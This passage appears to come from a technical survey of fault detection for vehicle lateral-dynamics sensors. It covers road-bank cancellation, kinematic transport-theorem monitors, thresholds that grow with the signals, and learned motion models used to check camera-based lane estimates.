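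Their example is similar to the lane example. The filter receives the yaw rate, lane offset and heading error, with noise of 0.05 m in the lane offset and 0.003 rad in the heading. It treats the road's curvature and sideways slope as unknown. In a five-second simulation, the car accelerated from 19 to 24 m/s, and its steering developed an offset of 0.1 degrees. Without noise, the speed-scheduled filter recovered the steering offset exactly, while a filter designed for a constant 19 m/s responded to the fault but never converged to its true size. With noise, the scheduled filter still performed better, and heavier smoothing made it more accurate but slower.

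Cancelling two disturbances with only three measurements leaves just one relation per time step over a long window. This relation amounts to the equation for J dω/dt, with the sideways speed calculated from the camera. It depends directly on the tyre stiffnesses, which the simulation assumed to be known exactly. It is also a poor check on the camera, because with the published parameters, a constant heading error of 0.01 rad disturbs it only as much as a steering offset of about 0.02 degrees would.

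Another approach prepares several filters in advance. *Robust Fault Detection for Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* designs robust parity residuals for a set of speeds, switches between them as the car's speed changes, and relies on their robustness at speeds in between. It demonstrates the method on measurements from a vehicle with a sensor fault. *Fault Detection and Isolation for Lateral Control of an Autonomous Vehicle* (van der Ploeg, 2018) reports that predecessors of the recalculated filters detected and isolated steering faults in both simulation and experiments.

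### Cancelling the slope of the road

Roads almost always slope slightly to one side so that rain drains off. An accelerometer can't distinguish this slope from cornering, because it measures every force on the car except gravity. On a slope of angle φ, a steadily turning car's accelerometer reads

a = v ω − g sin φ

On a road banked at angle φ, the obvious check on the gyro, a − vω (lateral acceleration minus speed times yaw rate), is wrong by g sin φ. A cross slope of 2.5% causes an error of 0.25 m/s², which at 25 m/s looks like a gyro bias of 0.01 rad/s. A 10-degree bank causes an error of 1.7 m/s².

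In *A Unified Approach Towards Fault Detection of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics Sensors*, Rehm and Otterbein (2005) worked on this problem at Bosch for stability systems, which brake individual wheels when a car starts to skid. They describe the usual remedy as setting large thresholds and adding rules that suspend the check in difficult situations. They note that most cars spend little time on steeply banked curves, but motoring journalists do much of their testing there, so false alarms on these curves were unacceptable.

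Their solution is a relation in which the slope cancels:

r = δ − L (ω/v + a/v_c²)

The effect of the slope cancels because it changes the tyre force and the accelerometer reading equally. The extra steering a car needs beyond what geometry requires depends on how hard its tyres push sideways. Apart from gravity, the tyres supply nearly all the sideways force on the car, so the accelerometer measures that push directly.

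Two older relations can already pick out a gyro fault, but they respond in the same way to an accelerometer fault and a banked curve. The new relation tells those two apart:

| Cause | a against steering | a against vω | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyro fault | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerometer fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banked curve | Yes | Yes | No |

But the new relation responds weakly to the accelerometer. For the illustrative car, an accelerometer error of 0.25 m/s² shifts it by the equivalent of only 0.04 degrees at the front wheels. An error of that size would be very hard to distinguish from the effect of the sideways slope that drains an ordinary road. Rehm and Otterbein present no test data, and they also assume steady driving, linear tyres, a negligible angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, and a healthy steering sensor.

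### Relations that need no tyres

Purely kinematic relations describe motion without the forces that cause it, so they don't include tyre stiffness, mass or friction. *Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Using Single and Double Transport* (Verma and Bernstein, 2023) builds a complete monitor from these relations.

Their starting point is the transport theorem, which relates the motion of a point as seen from the ground to its motion as seen from a turning vehicle. Let r_x and r_y be the components of the position vector between the vehicle and a fixed point, measured along the vehicle's forward and sideways axes. On level ground, the velocity relative to the ground has components

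V_x = dr_x/dt − ω r_y

V_y = dr_y/dt + ω r_x

The monitor can compute velocity from a radar's position measurements and a gyro's angular rate ω. It can also compute velocity without the gyro, by using a magnetometer to rotate the position into compass directions before differentiating. The two velocities should agree. Differentiating the position twice gives accelerations, which the monitor compares with the accelerometer readings.

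| Fault | Radar, magnetometer, gyro | Radar, gyro, accelerometers | Radar, magnetometer, accelerometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetometer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gyro | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accelerometer | No | Yes | Yes |

Each comparison has a forward and a sideways part, so the monitor can also identify which accelerometer has failed. It assumes that only one sensor fails at a time.

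Verma and Bernstein identified the faulty sensor in all four of their examples: a drifting accelerometer in simulation, a noisy radar and a faulty gyro on a small rover driving zigzags on a tennis court, and a biased accelerometer on a quadcopter. The faults were large, including radar noise of 1 m and an accelerometer bias of half a g. They set each threshold at twice the error seen earlier in the same run. They averaged over 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 250 m.

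A camera or lidar that locates a fixed landmark could replace the radar, though this wasn't tested. Noise would be the main obstacle. If offsets are sampled at 20 Hz with 0.05 m of noise, differentiating them twice by simple subtraction gives accelerations with a scatter of 49 m/s², about 5 g. The simulation used position noise of 1 mm and still needed an adaptive estimator to calculate the derivatives.

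Kinematic relations could also repair r1. An accelerometer and a gyro together measure how the car's sideways speed changes, so the check no longer has to assume that the car doesn't slide. But the slope of the road then affects the check again. If the monitor assumes level ground, a 2.5% slope adds a false sideways movement of 0.12 m after one second and 0.49 m after two. This replaces an error that depends on the tyres with one that depends on the road surface, which a detailed map could at least record.

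### Thresholds that grow with the signals

Unlike sensor noise, model errors usually grow with the motion. If a = 2 in y2 = a·y1 and the model's value for a is wrong by 10%, the false residual is 0.2 when y1 is 1 and 2 when y1 is 10. A fixed threshold is therefore too high in gentle driving or too low in hard driving.

Ding, Li and Liu (2022), in *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems*, derive a threshold that scales with the signals. They treat the whole record of inputs and outputs as one long vector z. The residual is the distance from z to the nearest record that the nominal model could have produced, and the model error has a known bound δ between zero and one. With p as that nearest record, a fault-free system without noise always satisfies

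‖residual‖ ≤ δ / √(1 − δ²) × ‖p‖

In the two-sensor example, δ is 0.043, the sine of the largest angle between the nominal line, a = 2, and the edges of the wedge. The resulting threshold lets y2 differ from 2·y1 by about 0.2 when y1 is 1 and by about 2 when y1 is 10. A fault that adds 1 to y2 therefore triggers the alarm in the first case but not in the second.

Ding and colleagues emphasise that this threshold falls relative to the simpler limit δ‖z‖ as a fault enlarges the residual. Squaring the two alarm conditions shows that exactly the same measurements satisfy both. However, the margin between the residual and this threshold is wider once a fault is present. In a feedback loop, the threshold also depends on the controller, and the controller settings that lower it make the loop more stable.

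The guarantee applies to linear systems and depends on how well δ is chosen. A bound that covers both dry roads and snow may be so large that the monitor detects very little in a bend. Because z adds metres to radians, its size depends on the units, and the engineer has to scale the signals sensibly first. On a straight road the threshold shrinks towards zero, so the monitor needs a separate allowance for noise.

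### Learning the motion model

An engineer can try to learn the model's errors from data instead of allowing for them. A neural observer estimates the state directly from recent measurements, as in the Audi study. A grey-box recurrent network keeps Newton's equations and learns only the uncertain parts, such as the tyre forces. An autoencoder compresses a stretch of motion data into a few numbers and reconstructs it. After training on fault-free drives, it should reconstruct unusual combinations of readings badly, and the reconstruction error is the residual.

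In the Audi results, the learned observer had the lowest error in every comparison, even though Bou Ghosn and colleagues set the Kalman filters' noise levels using the true errors on each drive, which aren't available on the road. However, they added no faults, so the results don't show how large the residual would become if a sensor failed. It could stay small if the observer takes the gyro as an input and follows its faulty readings. An autoencoder has a similar weakness if it learns to reconstruct almost anything, including faults.

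A more basic objection is that the checker now has the same problem as the network it checks, because nobody can specify the learned model's errors in advance. In the Audi study, the learned observer's error in sideways speed nearly quadrupled above 0.5 g, from 0.016 to 0.06 m/s, even though the test data came from the same car and the same collection of drives as the training data. Different tyres or a snowy road could increase the error further, and the monitor would attribute the resulting residual to the camera.

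Defenders of learned models can reply that training data can cover vehicle motion much more easily than images. The learned observer's input is 50 sets of eight readings, or 400 numbers, whereas a one-megapixel colour image contains three million. Physics also limits how those readings can change. Bou Ghosn and colleagues could plot every sample by its forward and sideways acceleration and see that hard manoeuvres were scarce, but there is no comparable plot for all the ways a road can look.

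The reply is sound for the quantities that the car measures. It is weaker for friction, load and tyre wear, which change how the car responds but don't appear on such a plot. The same readings at the start of a bend can lead to different motion on asphalt and on ice. Still, these hidden conditions are few, and an engineer can reproduce most of them on a test track, unlike the conditions that confuse a camera.

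A grey-box model can also limit the damage by capping its learned tyre force at the grip available on dry asphalt, so that even a badly wrong network can't predict an impossible turn. If the motion model is trained to predict the camera network's outputs, it will learn that network's regular mistakes and treat them as normal. Bou Ghosn and colleagues avoided this by training against a separate satellite and inertial reference, which a test car can carry even if production cars can't.
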